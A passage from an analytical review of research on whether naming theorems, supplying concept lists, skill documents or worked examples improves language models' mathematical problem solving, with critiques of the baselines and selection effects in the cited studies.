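Naming the area seems to add 31 points to Qwen3 Coder's accuracy compared with its first try, but fewer than 3 compared with simply asking again. A quarter of this model's first outputs were malformed, so much of the gain from a second try may have come from formatting the answer correctly. The two Gemma models gained 9 and 5 points from naming the area itself. Mazdarani and Toxtli kept every answer that was right the first time, so accuracy could not fall, which makes any second try look better than it would in an ordinary comparison of two prompts.

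Clues about which theorem to look for may have a drawback, because they can suggest that a theorem exists when none does. Gemma 3 27B named a theorem for a third of the invalid statements when it had been told the area.

Models also invoke theorems that do not apply. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked small models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to a triangle, and varied one of its angles. The answer should be yes only at 90 degrees. The models often leaned towards yes at other angles, and more so when the question contained the words "right angle" in a misleading context. Peng and colleagues use the term "premise oversight" for applying a theorem without checking its conditions. They measured it as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so their figures do not measure how often a model would make this error while solving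 a problem.

Naming the theorem can't correct premise oversight and might encourage it. Stating the theorem with its conditions is more likely to help, but the model still has to check that the conditions hold.

Peng and colleagues also describe an error in execution. They gave models a circle with centre O, a diameter AC, another point B on the circle, and the tangent AP at A. Two of the angles they asked about are right angles: OAP, because a tangent is perpendicular to the radius, and ABC, because it stands on a diameter. The models also tended to call other angles, such as BAP, right angles. They associated tangents with right angles but applied this to the wrong lines. Training on ordinary problems and solutions made this worse.

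Both kinds of error can occur in a single line of working. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a model has to simplify √(2.5² − 0.7²) / (2.7 − 2.5). It correctly applies the difference of two squares to get √5.76 in the numerator and finds that the denominator is 0.2. Then it cites the rule that √a/√b = √(a/b) and writes √(5.76/0.2), which it evaluates as 5.36. The correct answer is 2.4/0.2 = 12. Peng and colleagues label this an arithmetic error after a correct rule, but the model misused the second rule, which requires both numbers to be under a root.

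### When the model knows the theorem and can't carry it out

*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) is a clear case where execution was the obstacle. The models received drawings of small networks or pixel grids and had to count something in them exactly. One task was to count spanning trees, which are sets of edges that connect all the points without forming a loop. Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem reduces this to a single calculation. It uses a table with a row and a column for each point. The diagonal entries are the number of edges at each point, and the other entries are −1 where two points are joined and 0 where they are not. After one row and the matching column are deleted, the determinant of the remaining table is the number of spanning trees. For a triangle, this gives 2 × 2 − (−1) × (−1) = 3, which is right because removing any one of the three edges leaves a spanning tree.

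In one prompt condition, Liu added a short statement of a relevant theorem or algorithm. Liu calls these statements hints, but most of them are concepts, because they apply to every drawing of the same kind. The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash with a low thinking setting, changed as follows:

| What the model had to count | Help supplied | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spanning trees | Determinant formula | +8 points |
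| Ways to pair up all the points along edges | Determinant formula | −6 |
| Closed routes using every arrow once | Determinant formula | +3 |
| Sets of edges that share no point | Recurrence or table-filling method | −2 |
| Routes between two corners that visit no point twice | Systematic search | +2 |
| Closed routes using every edge once, in either direction | Procedure for listing the routes | +22 |
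| Separate black regions in a pixel grid | Region-labelling method | 0 |
| Black regions minus holes in a pixel grid | Formula using local patterns | 0 |

The model already scored 100% on both pixel-grid tasks, so its accuracy there could not rise. The 8 points for spanning trees amount to about five drawings, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across the four model configurations that Liu tested with this help, accuracy on the tasks with a determinant formula fell by an average of 3 points.

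Liu gives several reasons to think the models already knew the theorems. When asked to write a program instead of working through the answer in text, Gemini 3.8 Flash used a determinant in 62% of its programs for the three tasks that have a determinant formula, though the prompt had not mentioned one. When asked to classify the problem before coding, it chose the right class 96% of the time. The first result is better evidence, because the classification prompt listed determinants and matrix-tree theorems among the possible methods, so the 96% may overstate what the model could recognise unaided.

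The model could not finish the calculation in text. A 6×6 grid has 36 points, so Kirchhoff's formula requires the determinant of a 35×35 matrix, and a typical answer is around 500 billion. None of the 288 attempts to count the spanning trees of a 6×6 grid in text was exactly right, across all models and conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 63% of all the questions correctly in text and 93% when it wrote code for a computer to run. It had copied the drawing correctly in 115 of its 144 failures, so misreading the drawing was seldom the main difficulty. In the terms of the formula, rs was already high and e was close to zero on the large grids, so naming the theorem could add almost nothing to accuracy.

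The 22-point exception fits this explanation. For closed routes that may use an edge in either direction, the help was a procedure. It pairs up the edges in one of three ways at each point where four edges meet, then counts the combinations that produce a single continuous route. The smallest drawings have two to five such points, giving 9 to 243 combinations. Liu explains the gain by saying that the model can run this procedure in text but can't evaluate a large determinant. However, the task had only 32 drawings, and the number correct rose from 23 to 30.

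Supplying a procedure does not guarantee a gain either. The help for counting routes between corners was also a procedure, but accuracy rose by only 2 points. The model may well have been searching systematically already, and large grids have too many routes to list.

### Explaining how to use the theorem

More recent results on CHAMP problems look very different from those of 2024. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, Su, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote a short document for each concept or theorem and put the one or more documents a problem needed before it in the prompt. They used 223 problems from CHAMP and 747 from TheoremQA, whose questions each depend on one theorem from mathematics, engineering, physics or finance.

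| Model | CHAMP, alone | CHAMP, with document | TheoremQA, alone | TheoremQA, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 40.8% | 32.4% | 49.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 52.5% | 66.8% | 49.3% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 68.6% | 59.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 70.9% | 50.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.5% | 70.9% | 57.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.4% | 75.8% | 61.6% | 65.9% |

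Every model improved on both sets. Llama 3.1 8B gained 18 points from a document, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, had gained 2 points from a stated concept in the earlier 2024 experiment, starting from about the same accuracy. The two experiments differed in problem selection and grading, but that seems unlikely to account for so large a gap.

The documents contain much more than a statement. The one on Lah numbers is typical. A Lah number counts the ways to divide n things into k non-empty groups when the order within each group matters, and it equals

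(n!/k!) × C(n−1, k−1).

One TheoremQA question asks how many ways seven people can be divided into three committees and ranked within each. The answer is 840 × 15 = 12,600. A model that overlooks the ranking might instead use a Stirling number, which counts groups without an internal order, and answer 301. The document explains how to tell the two cases apart, lists the steps, suggests a check and works through a small example with four books on two shelves. It therefore helps a model recognize when the formula applies and use it correctly, as well as recall it. Su and colleagues had language models draft the documents, but many of the drafts on theorems read like encyclopedia entries, with formulas but no clear procedure, so experts added the missing steps.

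It is hard to tell which part of a document produces the gain, because the comparison has no control condition with an unrelated document of the same length. Su and colleagues did test a document chosen by keyword search from a collection of 26,262, most of which were not written for these problems. With it, Qwen3-4B scored 68.6% on CHAMP, nearly as much as with the right document, while Llama 3.1 8B scored only 27.8%. The search may often have found a relevant document that Qwen3-4B could use and Llama could not, or much of Qwen3-4B's gain may have come from something other than the specific theorem.

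The documents could also be closer to hints than they appear. The language models that drafted the TheoremQA documents had seen the test questions and their answers. The experts removed copied examples and anything that revealed an answer, but the choice of pitfalls could still reflect what the questions required.

Some of these theorems may have been new to the smaller models. Su and colleagues' results on medical calculations point more strongly to missing knowledge, because a clinical formula often contains constants that a model can't work out for itself. With the right document, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these problems rose from 22.0% to 73.5%, and Qwen3-235B's from 58.2% to 84.5%. But those documents included program code for the calculation, so they also helped with execution. A more direct test would be to have each model state the theorem or formula before seeing it. If the help supplies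 missing knowledge, most of the gain should come on problems where the model could not do so.

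## Concepts proposed by a model and used to guide its attempts

In the experiments on stated concepts, someone who had seen a solution chose the theorem. Nobody can do that for a problem still unsolved, but a model can propose theorems or strategies. Some proposals will be wrong, so the usual procedure is to try several. One model, the concept generator, reads the problem and lists up to ten ideas. An answering model then attempts the problem many times, with one of the ideas in the prompt each time. With 128 attempts and ten ideas, each idea gets 12 or 13 attempts. In the baseline, called repeated sampling, the answering model makes 128 attempts with only the problem in the prompt.

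### Step-back prompting, GuidedSampling and RLAD

*Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes step-back prompting, an early form of this approach that used only one attempt. A model names the principles behind a question, such as the ideal gas law, and then answers with those principles in its prompt. The accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L rose from 66.4% to 73.2% on high-school physics and from 70.9% to 81.8% on chemistry. More than 90% of the remaining physics errors were in the reasoning, not in the choice of principles. On GSM8K, the model scored 84.3%, against 84.4% with "Let's think step by step". Zheng and colleagues suggest that principles like addition are too simple to be worth recalling first.

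Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedSampling*, divided many attempts among several concepts. Their method asks a model to name one useful theorem, then shows it the list so far and asks for a different one, until it has no more to offer. They wanted to stop repeated attempts from all following the same idea. One MATH problem concerns the largest value of

(x − y) / (x⁴ + y⁴ + 6),

and 892 of 1,000 ordinary attempts used the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which consistently led to a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling only 77 did.

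The theorem does solve this problem, though, and the failed attempts misapplied it. Applying the theorem to x⁴, 1, 1 and 1 gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|x|. Adding the same inequality for y shows that the denominator is at least 4(|x| + |y|), which is at least 4(x − y). The fraction is therefore at most 1/4, and it reaches this value at x = 1 and y = −1.

Handa and colleagues reported that pass@50 on MATH improved by 21.8% on average. For each model and test set, however, they used the number of concepts that gave the best score, which favours their method. The solutions on MATH were hardly more varied than before, with 3.66 distinct concepts per problem instead of 3.54.

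In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one model to propose ideas and another to use them. The ideas, which they call abstractions, are short passages containing a technique, a fact or a warning. For a question about sets of divisors of 2025 whose least common multiple is 2025, the abstraction is to describe each divisor by its exponents of 3 and 5. The condition is then that the largest exponent of 3 in the set is 4 and the largest exponent of 5 is 2.

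Before training, abstractions lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a 2023 school competition from 86.4% to 78.0% but raised it from 33.8% to 36.3% on AIME 2025. After training, abstractions raised its AIME score from 38.0% to 42.5%. The small model's abstractions also raised the pass@1 of o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model, from 80.4% to 85.8%. Qu and colleagues report an AIME score of 48.3% for the best of four abstractions per problem, but choosing the best one requires knowing which attempts were correct.

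### GuidedSampling against a stronger baseline

Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, traced GuidedSampling's advantage to the sampling settings. The original experiment used a "top-p" of 0.5, which limits each choice of word to the most likely ones that together reach half the probability. If one word has more than half, the model has to choose it. Repeated attempts at the same prompt then tend to be nearly identical, whereas a new concept changes the prompt and can lead to a different attempt, so almost any variation in the prompt might look useful under these settings.

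They repeated the comparison using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in both conditions. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and paired each size as concept generator with each size as answering model, for 25 pairs. The answering models made 100 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems in each condition. GuidedSampling lowered pass@50 in 24 pairs, by up to 2.2 points, and raised it by 0.1 points in the other.

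The Qwen generators proposed only one to two concepts per problem on average, so the concepts offered little variety. But Llama 3.2 3B averaged 3.2 concepts, and its pass@50 also fell, from 88.1% to 86.7%. Better sampling settings can evidently provide much of the variety that concepts were meant to add. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) supports this with its finding that models solved different problems at different temperatures, and that combining temperatures added 7.3 points on average for small Qwen3 models.

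These problems left little room for improvement, because the Qwen baselines already had a pass@50 between 89.2% and 96.2%. A model that solves a problem on only 10% of single attempts has a pass@50 of 99.5% on it. The re-evaluation therefore does not show that proposed concepts are useless.

### Problems that a model has failed 100 times

Labiad and colleagues therefore kept only the MATH test problems that an answering model had failed in all of 100 attempts. They also changed the procedure. The concept generator now wrote all its ideas in one list of up to ten, and the prompt asked for ideas specific to the problem. The table compares pass@50 under both procedures, with each change averaged over the five concept generators:

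| Answering model | All difficulties: alone | Change, one concept at a time | Number of failed problems | Failed problems: alone | Change, one concept at a time | Change, list of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.2% | −1.3 | 493 | 18.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.8% | −0.4 | 274 | 16.6% | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.9% | −1.4 | 185 | 11.0% | +5.2 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.0% | −0.8 | 176 | 12.6% | +0.8 | +5.7 |
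| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.2% | −1.0 | 178 | 11.8% | +3.2 | +7.1 |

The lists helped in 22 of the 25 pairs, by up to 9.7 points. They did better than concepts proposed one at a time, but it isn't clear whether the number of ideas or their detail made the difference. The gains also concern a small share of the test, since an extra 7 points on 178 problems is about 13 of the 5,000 problems in the full MATH test set.

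The models had failed each of these problems 100 times, yet 50 attempts from a new run solved between 11% and 18% of them. This is a selection effect. A model that fails a problem 100 times probably has a small chance of solving it on each attempt, but that chance need not be zero. If the chance is 1%, the model has a 37% probability of failing 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 39% probability of solving the problem at least once in 50 new attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

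Labiad and colleagues rerun the baseline on the problems the model had failed, because comparing its score with concepts to the earlier score of zero would greatly overstate the concepts' value. In the best pair, the 7B model scored about 20.7% with concepts and 11.0% when it tried again without them.

A fresh baseline still leaves a subtler bias, because the filter discards problems that suit the plain prompt but keeps those that suit a different one. Suppose the plain prompt works 5% of the time on half the problems and never on the others, while a second prompt does the reverse. The two prompts are equally good overall, but the filter removes almost all of the first half and none of the second, so the second prompt appears to solve problems that are impossible without it. Even useless help could produce some gain on problems chosen this way, just by changing the prompt.

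### Training a small model to propose concepts

Labiad and colleagues next trained the 7B model to write lists for the 32B model, whose weights they left unchanged. From the DeepMath-103K collection, they kept 10,776 problems that the 32B model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For each training problem, the 7B model wrote eight lists, and the 32B model made 128 attempts with each list. A language model then compared the final answers with the reference answer.

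The better of two reward rules scored a list of concepts by the success rate of its best concept. The other gave a list 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. It gives the same reward whether a concept worked once by luck or half the time, so the generator has less to learn from. This rule caught up only after about 100 more training steps.

The test used 1,000 other DeepMath problems that the 32B model had failed in 128 attempts. A second test used 1,382 competition problems from Omni-MATH 2, chosen in the same way. In every row, the 32B model answers:

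| Help in the prompt | DeepMath, pass@1 | DeepMath, pass@64 | DeepMath, pass@128 | Omni-MATH 2, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 11.4% | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| Ten generic hints | 0.32% | 14.5% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| Concepts from the untrained 7B model | 0.77% | 20.6% | 28.9% | 15.0% |
| Concepts from the untrained 32B model | 0.82% | 23.8% | 33.8% | 15.3% |
| Concepts from the trained 7B model | 2.18% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 18.6% |

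The trained generator doubled pass@128 on DeepMath from a baseline of 19.0%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 17.0 to 23.4 points. Ten further baseline runs averaged 19.4%, so the original baseline was not unusually low. Writing a list of concepts takes less computation than a quarter of one attempt, so the two conditions use nearly the same amount of computation.

Training made the concepts more concrete. One test problem is to find the sum of x² and all the functions produced by integrating it repeatedly from 0 to x. The untrained generator proposed looking for a pattern, using the exponential series and confirming the pattern by induction. The trained generator calculated the first two integrals, x³/3 and x⁴/12. Together with x², these are the first three terms of the series 2x²/2! + 2x³/3! + 2x⁴/4! + …, whose sum is 2(eˣ − x − 1).

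The untrained list included the right series, but the 32B model solved the problem only with concepts from the trained list. Labiad and colleagues picked this example because the two lists led to different outcomes, so it can't show how common the pattern is. It resembles the earlier results in which naming a theorem helped less than explaining how to use it. Many of these "concepts" are closer to hints written by a second model, and the one in this example also contains the first lines of a solution.

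### How much of the gain comes from the ideas

The ten generic hints, such as "Look for symmetry, patterns, or invariants you can exploit", are a control condition. The 128 attempts were divided among them in the same way as among the concepts. The hints added 3.6 points on DeepMath and nothing on Omni-MATH 2.

In a second control, Labiad and colleagues shuffled the trained generator's lists so that each problem received a list written for a different one. Pass@128 was 23.9%, close to the result with generic hints. About 15 points of the 20-point gain therefore depended on the concepts being relevant to the problem. If the filter favours any change of prompt, that would explain the small gain from irrelevant lists.

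They also used a language model to check whether the concepts contained the answers. It found the correct answer in 0.44% of the concepts, and only 3% of the problems had at least one such concept. If that count is right, copied answers can explain at most 3 of the 20 points. The check does not cover intermediate results, such as the two integrals above, which can make a problem much easier without stating its answer.

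Labiad and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on the problems that Qwen2.5 32B had failed. They did not filter the problems again for Llama, so the selection was much less likely to bias the results towards the prompt with concepts. Concept lists from the trained 7B model raised Llama's pass@128 on DeepMath from 26.2% to 34.3%, compared with 28.9% when Llama wrote its own lists. On Omni-MATH 2 the gain was 1.5 points, which could be chance. Part of Qwen's 20-point gain may come from how the problems were selected, although Llama's smaller gains could also reflect its different ability or the generator having trained with another model.

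Grading errors could matter too. With 128 attempts per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted one incorrect answer in 1,000 would mark 12% of the problems the model couldn't solve as solved. This would affect both conditions, but the generator's reward came from the same judge, so training could in principle have favoured concepts that lead to answers it wrongly accepts. Labiad and colleagues leave evaluation that is robust to judge errors for future work.

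### A wider search and a better single attempt

Dividing attempts among concepts can help even when the average attempt gets no better. Suppose that one of ten concepts gives a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the other nine give none. If the model picks one concept at random and uses it for all 100 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving the problem at least once. If it makes ten attempts with each concept, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, although the average success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) is 2% either way.

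Labiad and colleagues observed this pattern when they held the total at 128 attempts and varied the number of concepts from the trained generator:

| Number of concepts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@128 | 22.7% | 28.1% | 32.7% | 36.5% | 39.8% |

Pass@1 stayed between 2.15% and 2.44% throughout, so more concepts did not make a typical attempt more accurate, but they made it less likely that all 128 attempts would rest on a bad idea. By one measure, the effective number of different solutions per problem also rose, from 50 with repeated sampling to 73 with trained concepts, although Labiad and colleagues chose the measure's setting to best separate the methods.

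Variety is not always an advantage over repeated sampling, because attempts spent on a bad concept are wasted. Let pⱼ be the chance of success with concept j, and let λⱼ = −ln(1 − pⱼ). If k attempts are split equally among the concepts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − e^(−kλ̄),

where λ̄ is the average of the λⱼ. Concepts therefore beat repeated sampling on a given problem only if λ̄ is higher than the same quantity for the problem alone. Adding another concept helps only if its own λ is above the average of those already on the list. For small probabilities, λ is nearly equal to p, so the concepts must improve the average attempt at that particular problem.

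Across a whole test set, though, pass@k can rise while pass@1 falls. Concept lists from the untrained 7B model lowered Llama's pass@1 on DeepMath from 6.2% to 5.7% but raised its pass@128 from 26.2% to 31.3%. This can happen when concepts hurt on problems that a model often solves and help on ones that it hardly ever solves. If its chance on one problem drops from 20% to 15%, 128 attempts will still almost certainly include a success. If its chance on another rises from zero to 2%, 128 attempts will include a success more than 90% of the time. Average pass@1 on the two problems falls, but average pass@128 rises. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) found a similar effect from raising the temperature, which can widen the range of useful results while lowering the quality of a single one.

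Another of Labiad and colleagues' experiments makes the difference especially clear. They trained the 7B model to answer problems itself, with the same training problems and method. On the DeepMath test it reached a pass@1 of 16.3% and a pass@128 of 24.7%. The 32B model with trained concepts had a pass@128 of 39.2% but a pass@1 of only 2.2%. They count this as a win for concepts, and it is one for a user who can check 128 answers. A user who wants a single answer would do far better with the small model. (The comparison flatters the small model somewhat, since the filter had removed only problems that the 32B model could solve.)

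A higher pass@k is therefore most useful when something can recognise the correct attempt, such as a program that checks proofs. Without a checker, one can take the most common answer, but concepts do not reliably make that answer more accurate. In Handa and colleagues' experiment, concepts raised the accuracy of majority voting on MATH from 51.2% to 64.2% for Qwen2.5 3B but lowered it from 50.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. A large k also gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck, which is why *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts.

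Most of this evidence comes from instruction-tuned models released in 2024. A reasoning model may already consider several approaches within one attempt, so a list of concepts could add less. Still, o4-mini improved with RLAD's abstractions, which suggests that some benefit can remain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found no benefit from asking recent GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models for several strategies on 80 problems, but all four already solved more than 95% of them with an ordinary prompt. Claude did worse when asked for several strategies, even though one correct strategy counted as a success. It missed eight problems that it solved when asked for one solution, and gained only one.

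## Worked examples, from base models to reasoning models

The effect of worked examples has changed greatly across generations of models. In 2022, adding reasoning to the eight examples in a prompt tripled one model's accuracy on grade-school problems. By 2025, examples barely improved the accuracy of many instruction-tuned models and lowered that of several reasoning models.

### The gains of 2022

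Wei and colleagues' main result came from PaLM 540B, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters. It scored 17.9% on GSM8K when the prompt included eight examples with only the answers, and 56.9% when the same eight examples included reasoning. The best earlier result, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 trained on GSM8K problems, combined with a second model that selected the best of its solutions.

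The benefit appeared only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models imitated the style of the examples, but their reasoning was illogical, and they were less accurate than when the examples gave only answers. The benefit also depended on how hard the problems were. On SingleOp, a set of one-step word problems, adding the reasoning made little difference or lowered accuracy.

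Kojima and colleagues ran PaLM 540B without examples. It solved 12.5% of GSM8K given the problem alone and 43.0% with "Let's think step by step". That sentence alone could therefore supply 30 of the 44 points that eight worked examples added. The examples added 14 points more than the sentence did, compared with 8 for the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. PaLM may have needed the examples more because it was a base model.

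More examples gave diminishing returns. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 78.7% with the sentence alone, 84.8% with two worked examples, about 90% with four and 93.0% with eight. The choice of examples seemed to matter fairly little. Three researchers on Wei's team each wrote out the reasoning for the same eight questions, and all three versions beat examples that gave only the answers by a wide margin.

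### Instruction-tuned models

In the CHAMP experiment, Mao and colleagues gave five worked examples to ten instruction-tuned models. These are the results in order of the models' accuracy without examples:

| Model | Problem alone | Five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 9.6% | +1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.9% | 13.0% | +1.1 |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 14.1% | 17.4% | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 16.3% | −4.4 |
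| Llama 3 8B | 20.7% | 22.2% | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.5% | 34.8% | +6.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.8% | 35.9% | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 | 41.9% | 38.1% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.1% | 53.0% | −5.1 |

(CHAMP lists Llama 3 8B at 20.7% here and at 21.1% in the comparison of concepts, for what should be the same prompt.)

Five of the six weakest models gained, and none of the four strongest did. This pattern is more convincing than any single model's result, because only GPT-3.5's change exceeds two standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, and one such result among ten models could be luck.

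GPT-3.5's gain may also have little to do with mathematics. The examples raised its accuracy from just below CHAMP's guessing rate of 33.0% to just above it, perhaps only by showing that every problem has a short, definite answer.

Cheng and colleagues ran a larger comparison on GSM8K and MATH, after correcting the scoring error that had made examples look useful. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and box its answer, so examples were no longer needed to get the model to reason. The researchers drew eight examples at a time from the training problems and tried seven ways of choosing them. The simplest was random selection, while others used the problems most similar to the test problem or the solutions with the most steps. The more elaborate methods selected for variety or scored whole sets of examples.

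For the Qwen2.5 models and most other recent ones, examples left accuracy about the same or lowered it, however they were chosen. The exceptions were tiny, with four or six examples with many steps putting two Qwen2.5 models about 0.2 points ahead of zero-shot on GSM8K, or two or three problems out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly every set of examples lowered accuracy. Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only once, but MATH has 5,000 test problems, enough that a gain of 2 points would have shown up.

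Some older and weaker models did benefit. Accuracy rose significantly for Llama 2 7B, Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B, whereas Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without examples. Qwen2.5 1.5B has less than a quarter as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, so size doesn't explain the difference, but it is a newer model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many step-by-step solutions in training that a few more in the prompt don't help. That would also explain the change since 2022, when Wei and colleagues found that models needed about 100 billion parameters to benefit from worked examples. By 2023 a model with 7 billion could benefit from them, and by 2024 a smaller one did best without them.

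To test whether the examples were too simple for strong models, Cheng and colleagues replaced the standard solutions with ones written by Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model, and by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tried these on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The new examples generally worked better than the standard ones, but overall they brought little or no improvement over zero-shot prompting. They beat it in a few cases, such as when the 72B model was given six examples by Qwen2.5-Max on MATH. The models also did not start checking and revising their own work as R1 does.

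### Examples that use the same skill

An example might still help if it uses the technique that the problem requires. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, had GPT-4 name the skill needed for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. It produced about 5,000 names, so they had it merge them into 117.

One problem asks for the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle whose area and perimeter are the same number. A triangle's area is half its perimeter times that radius, so the radius is 2. GPT-4 first labeled the problem "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation", which would fit few other problems. After the labels were merged, it became "understanding of triangles". To solve a test problem, GPT-4 chose a skill from the list and received eight solved training problems with that label.

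| Eight examples in the prompt | GPT-4 on MATH |
|---|---|
| A standard fixed set | 42.2% |
| Problems with complex solutions | 50.3% |
| Problems on the same topic, such as algebra | 50.3% |
| Problems that use the same skill | 53.9% |

The 11.7-point gain over the standard set overstates the value of matching skills, since switching to same-topic examples alone added 8 points. The 3.6-point advantage over same-topic examples, about five standard errors, is a better measure. Didolkar and colleagues did not include a zero-shot condition, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4 needed examples at all.

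They give the cube root of −25, rounded up to a whole number, as a problem where the skill mattered. After seeing examples from the same topic, GPT-4 wrote that a negative number has no real cube root. After seeing examples about exponents and roots, it calculated the root as about −2.92 and correctly answered −2.

Matching by skill also helped GPT-4 write programs to solve problems. On 500 MATH problems, it scored 52.0% when given four examples with code. When Didolkar and colleagues replaced three of the four with skill-matched solutions in prose, it scored 59.3%. That gain can't come from showing the model the right format, because only one example still had code. On GSM8K there was less room for improvement, and accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.3%.

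### Why skill-matched examples can hurt small models

*AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) tested skill-matched examples on five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On MATH, each model's accuracy with skill-matched examples was within half a percentage point of its accuracy with a fixed set of five examples. On GSM8K, skill matching lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 66.1% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 26.8% to 13.4% for Llama 3.2 1B.

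The researchers suspected that the averages concealed a gain on hard questions and a loss on easy ones. They had each model answer every question after the fixed examples, and a second model scored the steps of each answer. Questions with low-scoring answers counted as hard. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Questions | Fixed examples | Random examples | Skill-matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
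| Hard, algebra | 44.8% | 53.9% | 55.1% |
| Hard, geometry | 21.3% | 23.2% | 28.4% |
| Hard, GSM8K | 45.2% | 46.1% | 48.0% |
| Easy, algebra | 94.6% | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| Easy, geometry | 82.1% | 81.6% | 77.2% |
| Easy, GSM8K | 96.3% | 90.6% | 83.2% |

The comparison with the fixed examples is biased. A question counted as easy if the model's answer with the fixed examples looked right, so the fixed examples were bound to do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Any other prompt of equal quality would therefore seem to help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. On hard algebra questions, random examples scored 9 points higher than the fixed set, and skill-matched examples scored 10 points higher.

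Comparing skill-matched examples with random ones avoids most of this bias. In this comparison, matching raises accuracy by 1 to 5 points on the hard questions in the table and lowers it by 4 to 7 points on the easy ones. The pattern He and colleagues describe therefore seems real, but matching helps less than they report.

Their other analysis is sounder because it measures difficulty without any examples. They sorted MATH questions by how many attempts Qwen2.5 3B needed to solve them. Skill-matched examples did worse than the fixed set on questions the model had solved within two attempts, but better on questions that had taken more attempts or that it had failed eight times. The skill-matched examples also made the model's answers longer at every level of difficulty.

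He et al. call this overthinking and give two cases. In one, Qwen2.5 7B had to find a point whose coordinates were both negative. After the fixed examples, it found two candidates and used the condition to choose between them. After examples of algebraic technique, it worked through the algebra but overlooked the condition and guessed. In the other, trying a few small numbers was enough to find the answer, but after skill-matched examples of solving equations, the model set up a system of equations that it couldn't solve.

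AdaptMI addresses this by giving skill-matched examples only for the hard questions. This raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on MATH from 52.8% to 56.4%. A refined version, in which GPT-4o-mini identifies the skills missing from the model's first answer, reached 57.2%. Using the fixed examples and taking the most common of five answers gave 56.9%, so extra attempts could have improved accuracy about as much.

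It isn't clear why GPT-4 gained from skill matching and these models did not. He and colleagues suggest that extra material overloads small models. But Didolkar and colleagues also tested Mixtral 8x7B, which is much weaker on MATH than Qwen2.5 1.5B, and it scored 28.4% with skill-matched examples and 26.1% with same-topic ones. Mixtral may have gained because it found most MATH problems hard and so had few easy ones to start getting wrong, though Llama 3.2 1B solved only 14% of MATH and gained nothing. The two teams also labelled the problems differently and used different numbers of examples.

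### Long examples for reasoning models

By 2025, developers of reasoning models were wary of worked examples. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek evaluated R1 without examples out of concern that examples could lower the model's scores. It also cites OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which in August 2025 advised against chain-of-thought prompts, including both worked examples and instructions to think step by step.

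One suspicion was that the usual examples held reasoning models back because they dated from the time of weaker models and had short solutions. Wang and colleagues therefore used long chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 as examples. They searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the ones most similar to each test problem and put one or more of these in the prompt. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models distilled from R1. The distilled models should have been the most likely to benefit, because they had learned to reason by imitating R1's solutions.

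All five models did worse. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by roughly 6–16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell by 1–5% with one example and 4–8% with three.

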